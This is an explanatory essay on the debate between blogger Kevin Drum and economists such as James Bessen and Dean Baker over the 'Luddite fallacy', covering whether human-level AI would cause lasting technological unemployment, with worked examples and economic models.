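# Kevin Drum and the economists on the "Luddite fallacy" and technological unemployment

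## The Luddite fallacy and the dispute over it

The "Luddite fallacy" is economists' name for the supposed error of inferring that total employment must fall because machines destroy jobs. From 2013, the American political blogger Kevin Drum argued that this inference would become correct once machines matched human intelligence, because they would take the new jobs as well as the old ones. Economists and economics writers disagreed. James Bessen relied mainly on evidence from past mechanization, and Dean Baker pointed to slow productivity growth.

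Drum was a blogger, not an economist. He had a journalism degree, worked at RadioShack, wrote software manuals and then spent about two decades in software marketing, according to his obituary in Washington Monthly (2025), the magazine that hired him as its blogger in 2004. He moved to Mother Jones, a left-leaning magazine, in 2008 and started his own site, Jabberwocking, in 2021. A critic writing for Brookings, the Washington think tank, called his May 2013 essay on automation "influential" but accused him of technophobia. Drum died on March 7, 2025, aged 66, of multiple myeloma, a bone-marrow cancer whose treatment he had described to his readers in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times in *RIP Kevin Drum, nonpareil blogger on public policy, 1958-2025* (2025).

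Baker has a doctorate in economics from the University of Michigan. According to his website, he co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a research institute in Washington, in 1999, and his blog, Beat the Press, comments regularly on economic reporting. He wrote a weekly review of economic journalism from 1996 to 2006, according to the biography on CEPR's *Dean Baker* page.

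### The Luddites and the fallacy

The Luddite fallacy is named after English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816. Many of them were fighting about pay, though some did fear, as popular memory has it, that machines would leave them without work. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) examined the unrest by region in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. In Nottingham, where it began, workers complained mainly about low wages and working practices. In Lancashire, the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of finished cloth, clearly set out to slow mechanization itself.

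The Luddites lost. Parliament made breaking stocking frames a capital crime in 1812, and after 1815 factories quickly wiped out the small workshops of the handloom weavers and frame knitters. The weavers had at first benefited from machinery because mechanized spinning made their yarn cheap, but their wages and conditions deteriorated once power looms spread, according to a research summary from MIT. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, had believed that machinery was good for everyone, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* conceding that it could injure workers as a class. He reasoned that an employer who puts money into machines takes it out of the fund that pays wages. Still, he thought the case was a narrow one, and he expected higher productivity to raise saving and, in time, the demand for labor.

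Later economists almost entirely dropped the worry about technological unemployment. Ricardo had treated it as an open question, but by the late nineteenth century living standards were plainly rising, and the worry looked like a mistake in reasoning. Arthur Hadley, an economist who became president of Yale, argued in 1896 that employment had grown most in the trades where machinery had improved most.

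Economists often conflate the Luddite fallacy with the "lump of labor" fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. David Autor of MIT did so in a 2014 paper quoted by the economics blog EconoSpeak, writing that economists had rejected the Luddites' concerns as an example of the lump of labor. But the lump of labor is a premise about work, and a person can reach the Luddite fallacy's conclusion about employment without it, as Drum did. He could grant that human wants are endless and still ask whether people or machines would do the work of meeting them.

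The EconoSpeak blogger dislikes the label for another reason, calling the charge of fallacy "an alibi" that lets economists avoid the subject. Much of the post is polemic, but the blogger is right that people can perform only so much labor in a given period, and only part of that can be paid employment. Showing that the amount of work is not fixed does not by itself show that paid work will grow fast enough, or for the right people.

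### Temporary and lasting loss of work

Few economists ever denied that machines throw people out of work for a while. James Steuart accepted in 1767 that this could happen if an invention arrived very suddenly. J. B. Clark wrote in 1907 that progress could not go on "without causing temporary displacement of laborers", but thought that workers' own well-being required it to continue. John Maynard Keynes gave the problem its famous name in 1930, writing "We are being afflicted with a new disease ... technological unemployment", a line that *An IMF Agenda for Balancing Efficiency and Equity* (Loungani, 2016) uses as an epigraph. He too thought the trouble would pass, and attributed it to the "growing-pains of over-rapid changes". In the argument between Drum and the economists, the term has a stronger meaning, a lasting loss of work to machines. It would not cover a weaver who spends a bad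 year looking for work and then finds a job on the railway.

Economic historians disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution caused lasting technological unemployment. Mokyr and colleagues find no evidence of it on a large scale and describe the decline of the cottage trades as "by and large a one-generation affair". Ben Schneider disagrees in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of research he published in 2026. He studied hand-spinning, which around 1770 employed about 700,000 people in Britain, some 8 percent of the population and nearly all of them women. Spinning machines raised output per worker more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830 and eliminated the trade. When the Poor Law Commissioners surveyed parishes in the 1830s, 34 percent of the 1,563 that replied reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Most of the spinners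 did not find work in the new factories. In 1851 the jobs that the machines had directly created employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

Nobody kept unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider cannot say how many spinners never found other work. He also grants that the case is extreme in both the size of the trade and the speed of the machines. But his disagreement with Mokyr and colleagues is partly about whom to count. Handloom weavers had a recognized occupation, whereas women fitted spinning around the harvest and other jobs, and its disappearance left few records. For these women the "short run" lasted some sixty years, longer than most of them can have had left to work.

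### How compensation works

Most economists still expect employment to recover because of a process they call compensation. The financier Steven Rattner (2023) described it briefly in a newspaper column, *Full speed ahead on artificial intelligence*, when ChatGPT had revived the fear of automation among office workers. Drum reproduced the passage within days on his site, Jabberwocking, to attack it in *Please God, no more about the Luddites*.

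Rattner argued that when workers produce more per hour, their employers can raise wages, cut prices, or do some of each. Workers or customers then have more money to spend, and meeting the extra demand requires more production and more workers. "That, essentially, is how growth has always happened," Rattner wrote. The column opened with a riot in 1675, in which English textile workers dragged new looms into the street and burned them, as one episode in a very long history of fears that technology would destroy jobs.

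A small example shows where the jobs go. Say that a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a day and earns $20, that labor is the only cost, and that competition keeps the price down to cost. Cloth then sells for $2 a yard. If customers buy 1,000 yards a day at that price, 100 weavers have work. Now a new loom doubles what each weaver makes in the same hours, to 20 yards a day. Wages stay where they were, a yard costs $1 to make, and competition halves the price. What happens to the weavers depends on how much more cloth people buy:

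| Yards sold per day at the new price | Weavers at work | Daily spending on cloth | Change in jobs in other trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | $1,000 | +50 |
| 1,500 | 75 | $1,500 | +25 |
| 2,000 | 100 | $2,000 | none |
| 3,000 | 150 | $3,000 | −50 |

Employment in weaving rises only if sales more than double. If they do not, customers spend less on cloth than before and can spend the difference on other things. If sales stay at 1,000 yards, customers save $1,000 a day, which at $20 each is the pay of 50 workers, as many as the loom made redundant. Those 50 weavers have to find work wherever customers now spend the money, such as with a furniture maker or the railway. If sales triple, weaving draws workers from other trades. If the mill owner does not cut the price, the gain becomes profit or higher wages, and the result is the same as long as the owner or the weavers spend it.

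The total is 100 jobs in every row only because the example assumes that people spend all of the savings, that they spend them on things other people make, and that a redundant weaver can do the new job at the old wage. The last assumption failed badly for the hand-spinners.

### Weaving in the nineteenth century

Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law, has tested the loom story against the historical record. In a Slate article quoted in Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong* (2013), he wrote that nineteenth-century machines eliminated 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, but that the number of textile jobs quadrupled because cheap cloth sold in such large quantities. He repeated the 98 percent figure in *Toil and Technology* (2015) but wrote only that the number of factory weaving jobs had increased.

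The figures match his academic work reasonably well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Bessen puts the century's rise in labor productivity in cotton textiles at nearly thirtyfold and the rise in cloth consumption at a hundredfold. A thirtyfold rise in productivity means about 97 percent less labor for the same amount of cloth. With a hundredfold rise in consumption, total labor would have grown a little over threefold, which is close to a quadrupling. A more serious reservation is that growth in factory weaving doesn't show what happened to the people who had woven at home, who were the ones who lost out.

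Bessen also states the rule behind the example in general form. If *A* is output per worker, *p* the price and *D*(*p*) the quantity that customers buy at that price, then employment in the industry is

*L* = *D*(*p*) / *A*.

If firms compete and the wage holds steady, the price falls in proportion as *A* rises. A 1 percent improvement in *A* therefore changes employment by roughly (ε − 1) percent, where ε, the price elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which sales grow when the price drops 1 percent. Better machines add jobs to the industry if ε is above one and remove them if it is below one.

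For American cotton cloth, Bessen's rough estimate of ε is 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. A loom that doubled output would have multiplied weaving jobs by about 2.2 at the 1810 value, but cut them almost in half at the 1995 value. He argues that people who own one set of clothes will buy much more cloth when it gets cheaper, first for clothing and eventually for curtains, while people who already have all of that will not. The American broadwoven textile industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports account for part of the fall, especially after the mid-1990s. Popular accounts of weaving usually stop well before this decline. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen concludes that automation may not cause mass unemployment but can force workers into disruptive moves to new industries.

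### What compensation depends on

When one industry permanently cuts jobs, total employment depends on hiring in the others. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that is on the whole relaxed about AI and jobs, say new jobs elsewhere can more than make up for the losses as long as aggregate demand, the total spending of households, businesses and governments, holds up. Demand has fallen short in every deep recession, but governments and central banks know how to raise it.

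The other condition, which is harder to do anything about, is that the things customers buy with the money they save on cloth must need people to make them. In the nineteenth century they did. Mokyr and colleagues say the Luddites' fears did not come true because the machines could replace only a limited range of human activities and increased the need for other workers, from mechanics and supervisors to accountants, while new products created new trades such as telegraphy. Even at the loom, much of the saving in labor came from knowledge and skill that the weavers acquired, as Bessen found in *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008).

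Bessen acknowledges that his argument depends on machines making workers more productive rather than replacing them altogether. His model leaves out full replacement, which he considers rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. When machines replace people completely, he writes, demand for the product no longer matters "because there isn't any demand for humans". Ricardo made the same point two centuries earlier, in a private letter that Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) quote. If machinery could do all the work that labor does, he wrote, "there would be no demand for labor."

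In *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus* (Mother Jones, 2013), Drum conceded that past machines had ended up amplifying human labor and that there had still been jobs for everyone. But he did not believe that people would remain useful for the next round of new work. In his reply to Rattner, he wrote that a true artificial intelligence could also do any jobs it created "better and more cheaply than people".

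## Drum's case that machines would take the new jobs too

Drum agreed with economists that automation would keep creating new kinds of work. He denied that employers would need people to do it. His argument has four steps:

1. Engineers will build "true AI", Drum's term for machines that can do anything a human brain can do.
2. By definition, such machines can do any job, including jobs that nobody has thought of yet.
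3. They will do those jobs more cheaply than people.
4. Employers will therefore give the new jobs to machines, and compensation will stop working for people.

Drum repeatedly said that his argument depended on true AI arriving. In *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), which introduced his May 2013 essay, he began the economic half with "If AI is coming". He then asked whether he had proved his case and answered "Not by a mile." Drum (2017) told his critics that they could argue only that AI was not coming any time soon, or that people would still have jobs alongside it even if it was. He thought the second much harder to show, "but not impossible".

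Drum also allowed that a few jobs might survive. In a March 2024 footnote on Jabberwocking, he addressed readers who insisted that brains would always do some things better. Perhaps AI would surpass people at only 99 percent of everything, he wrote, but "it's mass unemployment either way."

### Muscle and brains

Economists based much of their confidence on the Industrial Revolution, but Drum thought it a poor guide because its machines supplied only power. In an essay for Mother Jones (2017), he wrote that trains were stronger than horses and looms more efficient than human muscle, but people had to tend them, and eventually there were as many jobs tending machines as there had been doing the work by hand. Intelligent robots, he argued, would need no tending because they would "manufacture themselves, program themselves, repair themselves, and manage themselves".

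The economist Brad DeLong drew a similar distinction, which John Lewis, an economist at the Bank of England, discussed on the bank's staff blog in 2016. DeLong argued that for most tasks machines had already replaced people as a source of energy and manipulation, but people were still the only source of intelligence, perception and reasoning. In an example of Lewis's, firms own nets and hire fishermen to use them. A better net lets each fisherman catch more, so an extra fisherman is worth more to the firm and wages rise. But wages rise this way only as long as it takes a fisherman to use the net. Lewis granted that thinking machines might one day displace workers as motor vehicles displaced horses, and that a person could believe this without committing the lump-of-labor fallacy, but he doubted it would happen soon.

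A reader of Jabberwocking reasonably asked why AI should end mental labor when engines did not end manual labor. Millions of people in rich countries still do mainly physical work, two centuries after machines outdid human muscle. Drum's distinction suggests that steam engines did not replace bricklayers because bricklaying also takes eyesight and judgment, which the engines lacked. But this makes Drum's forecast harder to fulfill, since a machine would have to match all three abilities before it could replace a bricklayer.

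### The exchange with Bessen and Lee

Drum's quarrel with Bessen began in October 2013 with Bessen's column *No, technology isn’t going to destroy the middle class*. The economist Tyler Cowen had predicted that the 10 to 15 percent of people skilled at working with smart machines would become very rich while everyone else's wages stagnated or fell. Bessen replied that people had been making such predictions since Marx and had generally been wrong, and that "intelligent machines per se are not new".

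Writing in Mother Jones (2013), Drum called this "the worst possible case" for the middle class. He objected that neither a spinning machine that stopped when a thread broke nor a cash machine had any real intelligence, and that both needed people. The figures for cash machines support him, although critics of the Luddites usually cite them for the opposite purpose. According to Techdirt, American banks had 60,000 cash machines and 485,000 tellers in 1985, and 352,000 machines and 527,000 tellers in 2002. Bessen's explanation, which Lewis repeats, is that branches needing fewer tellers were cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers moved from handling cash to dealing with customers. That work was open to tellers because cash machines could not do it, but Drum was asking about machines that could.

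Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, called Drum's post "uncharacteristically thoughtless and sneering". Drum admitted to a bit of sneering and replied the next day by citing Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that living standards could never rise for long because any gain in food production would lead to more children and push wages back down. Drum argued that Malthus had been right about all of human history up to about the year he published. The plow, the printing press and the cotton gin had produced no lasting rise in ordinary people's living standards. Mechanical power then produced one, ending a pattern thousands of years old.

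The analogy shows only that a long record can mislead. Drum said much the same, writing that the Luddites' mistake "should certainly give us pause" and was "the beginning of the argument". A decade later, in his reply to Rattner, he said more bluntly that there had been only one Industrial Revolution and that nobody should generalize from "n=1". That is a little unfair to Bessen, who had studied many industries over two centuries. But people supplied the intelligence in every one of them, and Bessen left machines that replace workers completely out of his model, so more cases of the same kind would not settle the matter. Drum had no historical case either, so his argument had to rest on the definition of true AI and a forecast that it would arrive.

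### Whether true AI will arrive

Drum based that forecast mainly on the growth of computing power. The economist Robin Hanson objected that artificial intelligence "takes software, not just hardware". In Quartz's *Robots will take our jobs, but it's hard to say when*, the head of an AI research institute made the same objection to Drum's 2013 essay. Computers had long matched the processing power of a honeybee's brain, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could survive outdoors, find its own energy and help build a home. Drum had spent at least ten paragraphs on hardware and one sentence on the difficulty of software.

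Drum's 2017 essay was somewhat better. He conceded that computers with millions of processing cores working in parallel still presented "enormous programming challenges", and that their design might not suit imitating a mind, but he expected breakthroughs as programmers gained experience. He also dismissed the question of whether such machines would really be intelligent, since employers care only whether they can do the work.

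By late 2026, software is a much smaller obstacle than Hanson's remark suggested. The leading AI models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People still need to steer much open-ended work. Physical work has been harder to automate, which *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) attributes to the large amount of computation that seeing, moving and handling objects can require.

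### Whether machines could do every job

Another reader of Jabberwocking accused Drum of begging the question: "If you assume mass unemployment, the result is mass unemployment". The objection is partly right. If a machine counts as true AI only when it can do everything a brain can do, then by definition it can do the mental part of any new job. The definition is still useful because it shows that the new occupations economists usually point to would not protect workers from such a machine. But it can't show that anyone will build the machine, and it doesn't cover the physical part of jobs such as bricklaying.

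In 2013, a Brookings critic accused Drum of lacking humility about the future. Drum had written that the weavers' successors found work "no one could have imagined just a few decades before", and the critic answered that people still cannot imagine what work will exist in a few decades. The objection misses Drum's argument, which does not depend on knowing what the new jobs will be, but it is a fair warning about machines that fall short of true AI.

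The critic's better point was that if technology reduced the demand for labor by a quarter, everyone might work 25 percent less, instead of a quarter of workers losing their jobs. A companion piece, Brookings' *A Cheerful Welcome to the Robots, Our Future Work Overlords*, added that people could afford shorter hours because machines would make goods cheaper, and that the extra leisure would create jobs in entertaining and informing one another. Shorter hours are a plausible response to losing a quarter of the work. But if machines did nearly all of it, a person living on wages would earn almost nothing, even if few people were out of work. Drum also expected basic goods to become "cheap as dirt", but because they would still not be free, he thought governments would have to redistribute income.

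The economist Adam Ozimek argued that machines better than people at everything would also be better at teaching, and could train people for whatever work suited them best. Drum accepted that education would improve but denied that it would help. He said the best schooling would not turn an ordinary worker into Einstein, or make that worker useful to robots that already surpassed everyone.

Lee raised a more serious objection in 2016. In health care and education, he wrote, customers are mainly buying "relationships to other human beings, and those can't be automated". Drum replied in *Health Care and Education Will Be Among the First to Fall* (2016) that they could be. A robot teacher would have endless patience and could tailor lessons to each child. A robot doctor would have more time than a human doctor who had set aside ten minutes for the visit. Drum thought people were easily fooled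 about warmth, so an easy manner and some feigned interest would usually be enough. By 2017 he was predicting that robots would be "more loved than other humans" within 20 or 30 years.

That answers the claim that a machine could never seem caring, but it doesn't address customers who know which is the machine and still want the person. Lee argued in a 2017 article quoted by the Niskanen Center that contact with people is a selling point of fancy restaurants, farmers markets and fitness classes. A machine's intelligence doesn't matter in these cases, because customers are partly paying for a human. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided that cutting staff had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. The example supports Lee well because making coffee is easy to mechanize. But we can't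 infer from one chain's staffing how many people an entire economy would employ for human contact, and customers need incomes of their own to pay for it.

### The price of a machine-hour

In his reply to Rattner, Drum treated low cost as part of the definition too. In 2017 he had given reasons for it: robots would be faster and more reliable, and could work 168 hours a week instead of 40. But a machine that matches a person can still cost far more. Drum put the price of a computer with roughly the raw power of a human brain at more than $100 million in 2017 and expected it to fall below $1 million within ten years. Spread over five years of round-the-clock use, $100 million comes to nearly $2,300 an hour. At $1 million, the cost is about $23 an hour before paying for electricity or a robot body, so the saving on an ordinary American wage would not be large.

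Even a cheap and superior machine need not put a person out of work. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a less able producer can still be worth employing when the abler one's time is scarce and worth more elsewhere. Econlib's example is a master weaver who is better than the apprentice at everything, including winding yarn onto bobbins. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because winding them would take the master away from the loom.

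Suppose an hour of machine time can produce either $1,000 worth of research or $100 worth of care for the elderly, while an hour of a person's time produces $20 worth of care. The machine is five times as productive at care. But if machine time is scarce and there is enough research to fill all of it, using an hour for care gives up $1,000 to gain $100. Employers therefore use the machines for research and hire the person for care.

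Now suppose that manufacturers can supply as many more machine-hours as anyone wants at $5 each. A care home can get the person's hourly output from a fifth of a machine-hour, which costs $1, so it will not pay the person more than that. The most a person can earn is the value of the care or the cost of having a machine provide it, whichever is lower:

| Price of a machine-hour | Cost of replacing an hour of human care | Most the person can earn per hour |
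|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 | $20 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 | $1 | $1 |

The person has a comparative advantage in care in every row, so there is always something useful for them to do, but it may not pay enough to live on. In the last row, the person would in practice be unemployed if the minimum wage were above $1 or if they had any better way to get by.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) made the best-known case for the optimistic positions. He accepted that AI might become better than people at everything, but argued that most people could still have well-paid jobs because computing power would always be limited, and using it for one thing would mean giving up another. He argued that abundance would not change this, because more AI would make society richer, a richer society would want more AI, and the value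 of AI's best uses would keep rising.

That last step requires something to limit the supply of machines. Otherwise, high demand raises the price of a machine-hour only until it becomes profitable to build more machines. If builders can keep supplying machine-hours at $5, competition will hold the price near $5, however valuable the best research may be. When Smith reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible, given limits on AI that did not apply to people. One possible limit is the cost of a chip factory, which has tended to double every four years. Limits on energy and land are more worrying, because people need them too. A $1 wage would go further if care cost a twentieth as much, but not if demand from data centers had raised the price of food and electricity. Smith noted that horses lost their place partly because the urban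 land used for stables had become worth more for other things.

Drum called Smith's argument clever and replied with an example. If aliens invaded, people might grow their own food so that every robot could fight, even if the robots were better farmers. He thought it would take something that extreme to keep people at work. Once the world had enough computing power, doing human jobs by machine would take a tiny fraction of it, perhaps 0.01 percent, and society would not condemn itself to "lives of drudgery" to free up so little. Drum conceded, correctly, that the size of the fraction was technically irrelevant. His remaining objection was political, and it describes people choosing to let machines do the work, which is different from being unable to find work.

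### Models of full automation

Recent economic models support parts of both positions. In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and models what happens as that power grows. He separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, which isn't essential to growth. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Restrepo writes that much of today's work may never be worth the computing power needed to automate it (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

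Restrepo, then, sides with Smith that people would still have work to do. But wages in the model move toward the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, which is the limit in the care example, and labor's share of national income approaches zero. That is closer to Drum's picture, in which the owners of machines receive nearly all the income. Labor's share can shrink this way without wages falling. If workers went on earning $10 trillion a year while the economy grew from $20 trillion to $1,000 trillion, their share would drop from half to 1 percent.

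The result depends on how hard the remaining work is to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* drops Restrepo's assumption that all types of task are equally costly to automate and allows physical tasks to require much more computation. If some essential physical work costs too much to automate, people keep doing it for a long time, and labor keeps a positive share of income even as the economy grows. That share stays positive indefinitely only if the work is impossible to automate or computing power stops growing.

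Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Let *a* be the rate at which machines take over tasks and *G* the rate at which the economy can accumulate capital. Let σ, which is below one here, measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the long run, wages grow at

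- *a* / (1 − σ), if *a* is no more than *G*(1 − σ);
- (*G* − *a*) / σ, if *a* is above that but no more than *G*;
- zero, if *a* is greater than *G*.

If *G* is 4 percent a year and σ is one half, automation at 1 percent a year raises wages by 2 percent a year, and automation at 2 percent raises them by 4. Faster automation then slows wage growth, to 2 percent when automation reaches 3 percent. Above 4 percent, wages stop growing and labor's share of income falls toward zero. Workers gain at the slower rates because the tasks that machines can't yet do become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper and more plentiful. Smith notes in summarizing the paper that when machines take over the last of those tasks, wages collapse abruptly, though not to zero, because people go from complementing the machines to being poor substitutes for them.

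This makes the 1 percent that Drum conceded in his footnote more important than he thought. He assumed that if machines did 99 percent of everything, nearly everyone would be out of work. In Korinek and Suh's model, a small share of work that only people can do may be enough to keep wages rising, as long as automation does not outpace investment.

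## What slow productivity growth shows

While Drum was forecasting what machines would do once they matched people, Dean Baker asked whether machines were already replacing workers, and he looked for the answer in labor productivity, or output per hour worked. In *The Future of Work*, he called the American debate about robots "bizarre" because productivity had been growing slowly, whereas mass replacement would make it grow quickly. He also argued that faster growth should bring higher wages and living standards "in a well-working economy". He could be right about one claim and wrong about the other, because slow growth is evidence about what machines are doing now, but not about what would happen to workers if growth sped up.

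### Fewer hours for the same output

If a machine takes over a job and output stays the same, that output requires fewer hours of human work. Mass replacement should therefore show up as fast productivity growth, as Baker argued in *The job-killing-robot myth* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) and many times afterwards. American productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and again from 1995 to 2005. But in *The Data Defying Job-Killing Robot Myth* (2017), Baker put the rate at 1.2 percent over the previous ten years and 0.6 percent over the previous five. In *The Robots Taking the Jobs Industry* (CEPR, 2019), he put the rate since 2006 at under 1.3 percent and saw "absolutely zero evidence" of mass displacement.

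How fast would growth have to be? If output grows at a yearly rate *q* and hours of work at a rate *h*, productivity grows at

(1 + *q*) / (1 + *h*) − 1.

Suppose that half of all work hours disappear over 20 years, which makes *h* about −3.4 percent. If output stays level, productivity doubles, which takes growth of 3.5 percent a year. If output also grows by 2 percent a year, productivity has to grow by 5.6 percent a year.

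| Work hours lost over 20 years | Yearly productivity growth if output stays level | Yearly productivity growth if output grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| 75% | 7.2% | 9.3% |

In a growing economy, then, losing even a quarter of all work would require faster productivity growth than in either boom. The middle column shows a gap in Baker's argument, because in a stagnant economy a quarter of the work could disappear at the slow rates of productivity growth he quoted. But the American economy was growing in the late 2010s, and employers were adding hours.

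These national averages can hide great upheaval in a single industry. In mid-2026, Baker acknowledged in *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data* that some software companies might have cut their staff by more than half. He wrote that the national figure would soar only if hotels, hospitals and hair salons also saw gains, or if the gains where AI did work were massive.

### What faster growth would do to jobs

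Baker based his claim that faster productivity growth would not cause unemployment on the two booms. Between 1947 and 1973, unemployment was low and wages rose quickly. In the late 1990s, unemployment fell to levels that many economists had expected to set off spiraling inflation, and workers in the middle and at the bottom got their only sustained real raises in four decades. Part of Baker's explanation is that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to slow hiring when it fears that rising wages will push up prices. If each hour of work produces more, employers can raise wages without raising prices, and the Fed can let hiring continue.

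Baker does not think workers gain automatically. He wrote on his blog that most of the benefit from 1980 to 2010 went to people at the top of the wage scale, such as executives and doctors, and he thinks tight labor markets and strong unions help spread it. He also blames patents and copyrights for much inequality. Without them, he argued in 2017, a household robot might cost a few hundred dollars and everyone could own one. If there were still too little work, people could work shorter hours or the government could send out checks to raise demand.

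In May 2026, Baker argued for shorter hours in *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*. American law generally makes employers pay a 50 percent premium for hours beyond 40 a week. Baker would start the premium at 34 or 36 hours, raise it to 75 percent, and require two or more weeks of vacation along with paid sick days and family leave. Workers in Germany and France already work 20 to 25 percent fewer hours a year than Americans. He thought such laws had a better chance in Congress than a universal basic income, since the Senate had recently failed to pass even a modest increase in the child tax credit.

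Baker wrote that, as a "crude approximation", 20 percent fewer hours per worker would mean 20 percent more jobs. If total hours stay the same, the increase is 25 percent. Holding total hours fixed is the lump-of-labor assumption, which economists usually accuse the Luddites of making. Baker can defend it here because he is describing an economy in which AI has already reduced the hours employers want.

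Pay is a harder problem. If half of all work vanished and everyone went from 40 hours a week to 20, hourly wages would have to double to keep weekly incomes the same. If total output stayed the same, each hour would produce twice as much, so employers could afford the raise, but an overtime law would not force them to give it. And if cheap machines could do the same work, they would limit what anyone could earn in an hour, however short the week was.

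The booms are also a poor guide to much faster growth. In 2019, Baker asked whether growth of 4 or 5 percent would bring anything except faster raises and shorter hours. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, suggested in August 2026 that the speed of growth could be a problem. Past technologies as important as AI added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade or two, and the economy easily absorbed the workers they displaced. If AI added 5 to 10 points for a few years, it might displace people faster than other employers could hire them. The loss of work would still be temporary unless machines took the new jobs too, as Drum believed they would.

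### "AI doesn't exist yet"

Baker and Drum addressed the same question but were not replying to each other. Drum was responding to Matthew Yglesias, who argued in Vox in 2015 that slow productivity growth showed robots were not taking jobs, and to James Surowiecki, who made a similar case in Wired in 2017. Drum told both that true AI had not arrived.

In *Robots*, his Mother Jones reply to Surowiecki, Drum ranks the productivity argument as one of the two "absolute worst" arguments against the prospect of mass unemployment. He agreed that productivity growth was low and that this meant AI was not yet taking jobs. "That's because AI doesn't exist yet," he wrote. He guessed that the first glimmers of true AI would appear in about ten years and full AI 20 or 30 years after that, in roughly 2047 to 2057.

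So in 2017 Drum and Baker agreed about the present. Baker conceded that driverless cars and other inventions might one day displace workers on a large scale. He doubted it mainly because official forecasters, such as the Congressional Budget Office, expected no great acceleration in productivity growth. But he admitted that forecasters had missed both the 1995 upturn and the 2006 slowdown, so their agreement was not much reassurance.

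Drum had an explanation for why people might fail to see the change coming. In his 2013 essay, which *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology* quotes at length, he asks the reader to imagine filling an empty Lake Michigan. You add one fluid ounce of water in 1940, then twice the previous amount every 18 months. By 1970 you have 16,000 gallons, about enough for a suburban swimming pool. In 2010 there are still only a few inches of water here and there. By 2020 the water is about 40 feet deep, and by 2025 the lake is full.

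The water stands for computing power. If it doubles every 18 months, the lake is half full 18 months before the end, one-eighth full four and a half years before, and about a thousandth full fifteen years before. The analogy is a decent answer to the Brookings critic, who pointed out that the fastest computers had become a billion times faster while unemployment stayed low. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, and Drum's lake needs more than fifty to fill.

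But Baker was measuring work, not computing power, and the amount of warning depends on how computing power affects work. Suppose that the share of work done by machines grows like the water in the lake, doubling every 18 months until it reaches 100 percent, while total output stays level. Between nine and seven and a half years before machines do all the work, productivity grows by about 1 percent a year, too little to alarm anyone. Over the next three 18-month periods, the annual rate rises to 2.2 percent, then 4.7 percent, then nearly 11 percent, and machines still do only a quarter of the work at the end of the third. Anyone watching the figures would have about five years' warning. But if machines were of little use until they could do whole jobs, there might be almost no warning.

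Drum's reply therefore weakens slow growth as evidence about the future, but it makes his own prediction hard to check early, because any number of slow years would fit it. He made the same argument in Jabberwocking's *AI is going to replace low-wage workers*, where he wrote that the limits of current models "won't last long". One reader, who saw a booming job market and no sign of a crash, asked when the signs would appear. The reply is also less complete than it was in 2017, when "not yet" applied to nearly everything, because by late 2026 AI models could do a good deal of paid work.

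To answer Baker's claim that faster growth would be good for workers, Drum had to return to his argument from the definition of true AI, because he could not refute that claim by pointing to the absence of true AI.

### Why the figures might miss automation

Ryan Avent, an economics journalist, argued that rapid automation could keep productivity growth slow. Noah Smith's *Robuts takin' jerbs* (2017) quotes the argument at length. Workers who lose their jobs to machines still need an income, and where the safety net is thin they compete for whatever low-skilled work they can get. Wages stagnate or fall, so employers find it worth hiring people for jobs that produce very little. Cheap labor also gives employers less reason to invest in labor-saving machines.

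Suppose an economy has 50 factory workers who each produce $40 worth of goods an hour and 50 service workers who each produce $20 worth of services, for an average of $30. New machines then double what each factory worker produces, but the factories make no more goods than before, so 25 factory workers lose their jobs. If they stay unemployed, the other 75 workers produce an average of $40 an hour, and measured productivity rises by a third. If they find odd jobs producing $10 an hour, the average for all 100 is $32.50, a rise of only 8 percent.

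The odd jobs hide most of the automation in the productivity figures, but the people doing them are employed. Avent's argument explains how machines could hold down pay without a productivity boom, which is a different problem from technological unemployment.

Smith found another limit to the argument in a model that the economist Paul Krugman had built from it. In the model, an economy makes one good by two methods, one using many machines and the other many workers. If only the machine-heavy method improves, wages fall and workers move to the labor-heavy one. But faster improvement in the machines still raises overall productivity growth, so better robots alone can't explain a slowdown. The labor-heavy method would also have to stop improving, and the underlying problem would then be too little technical progress.

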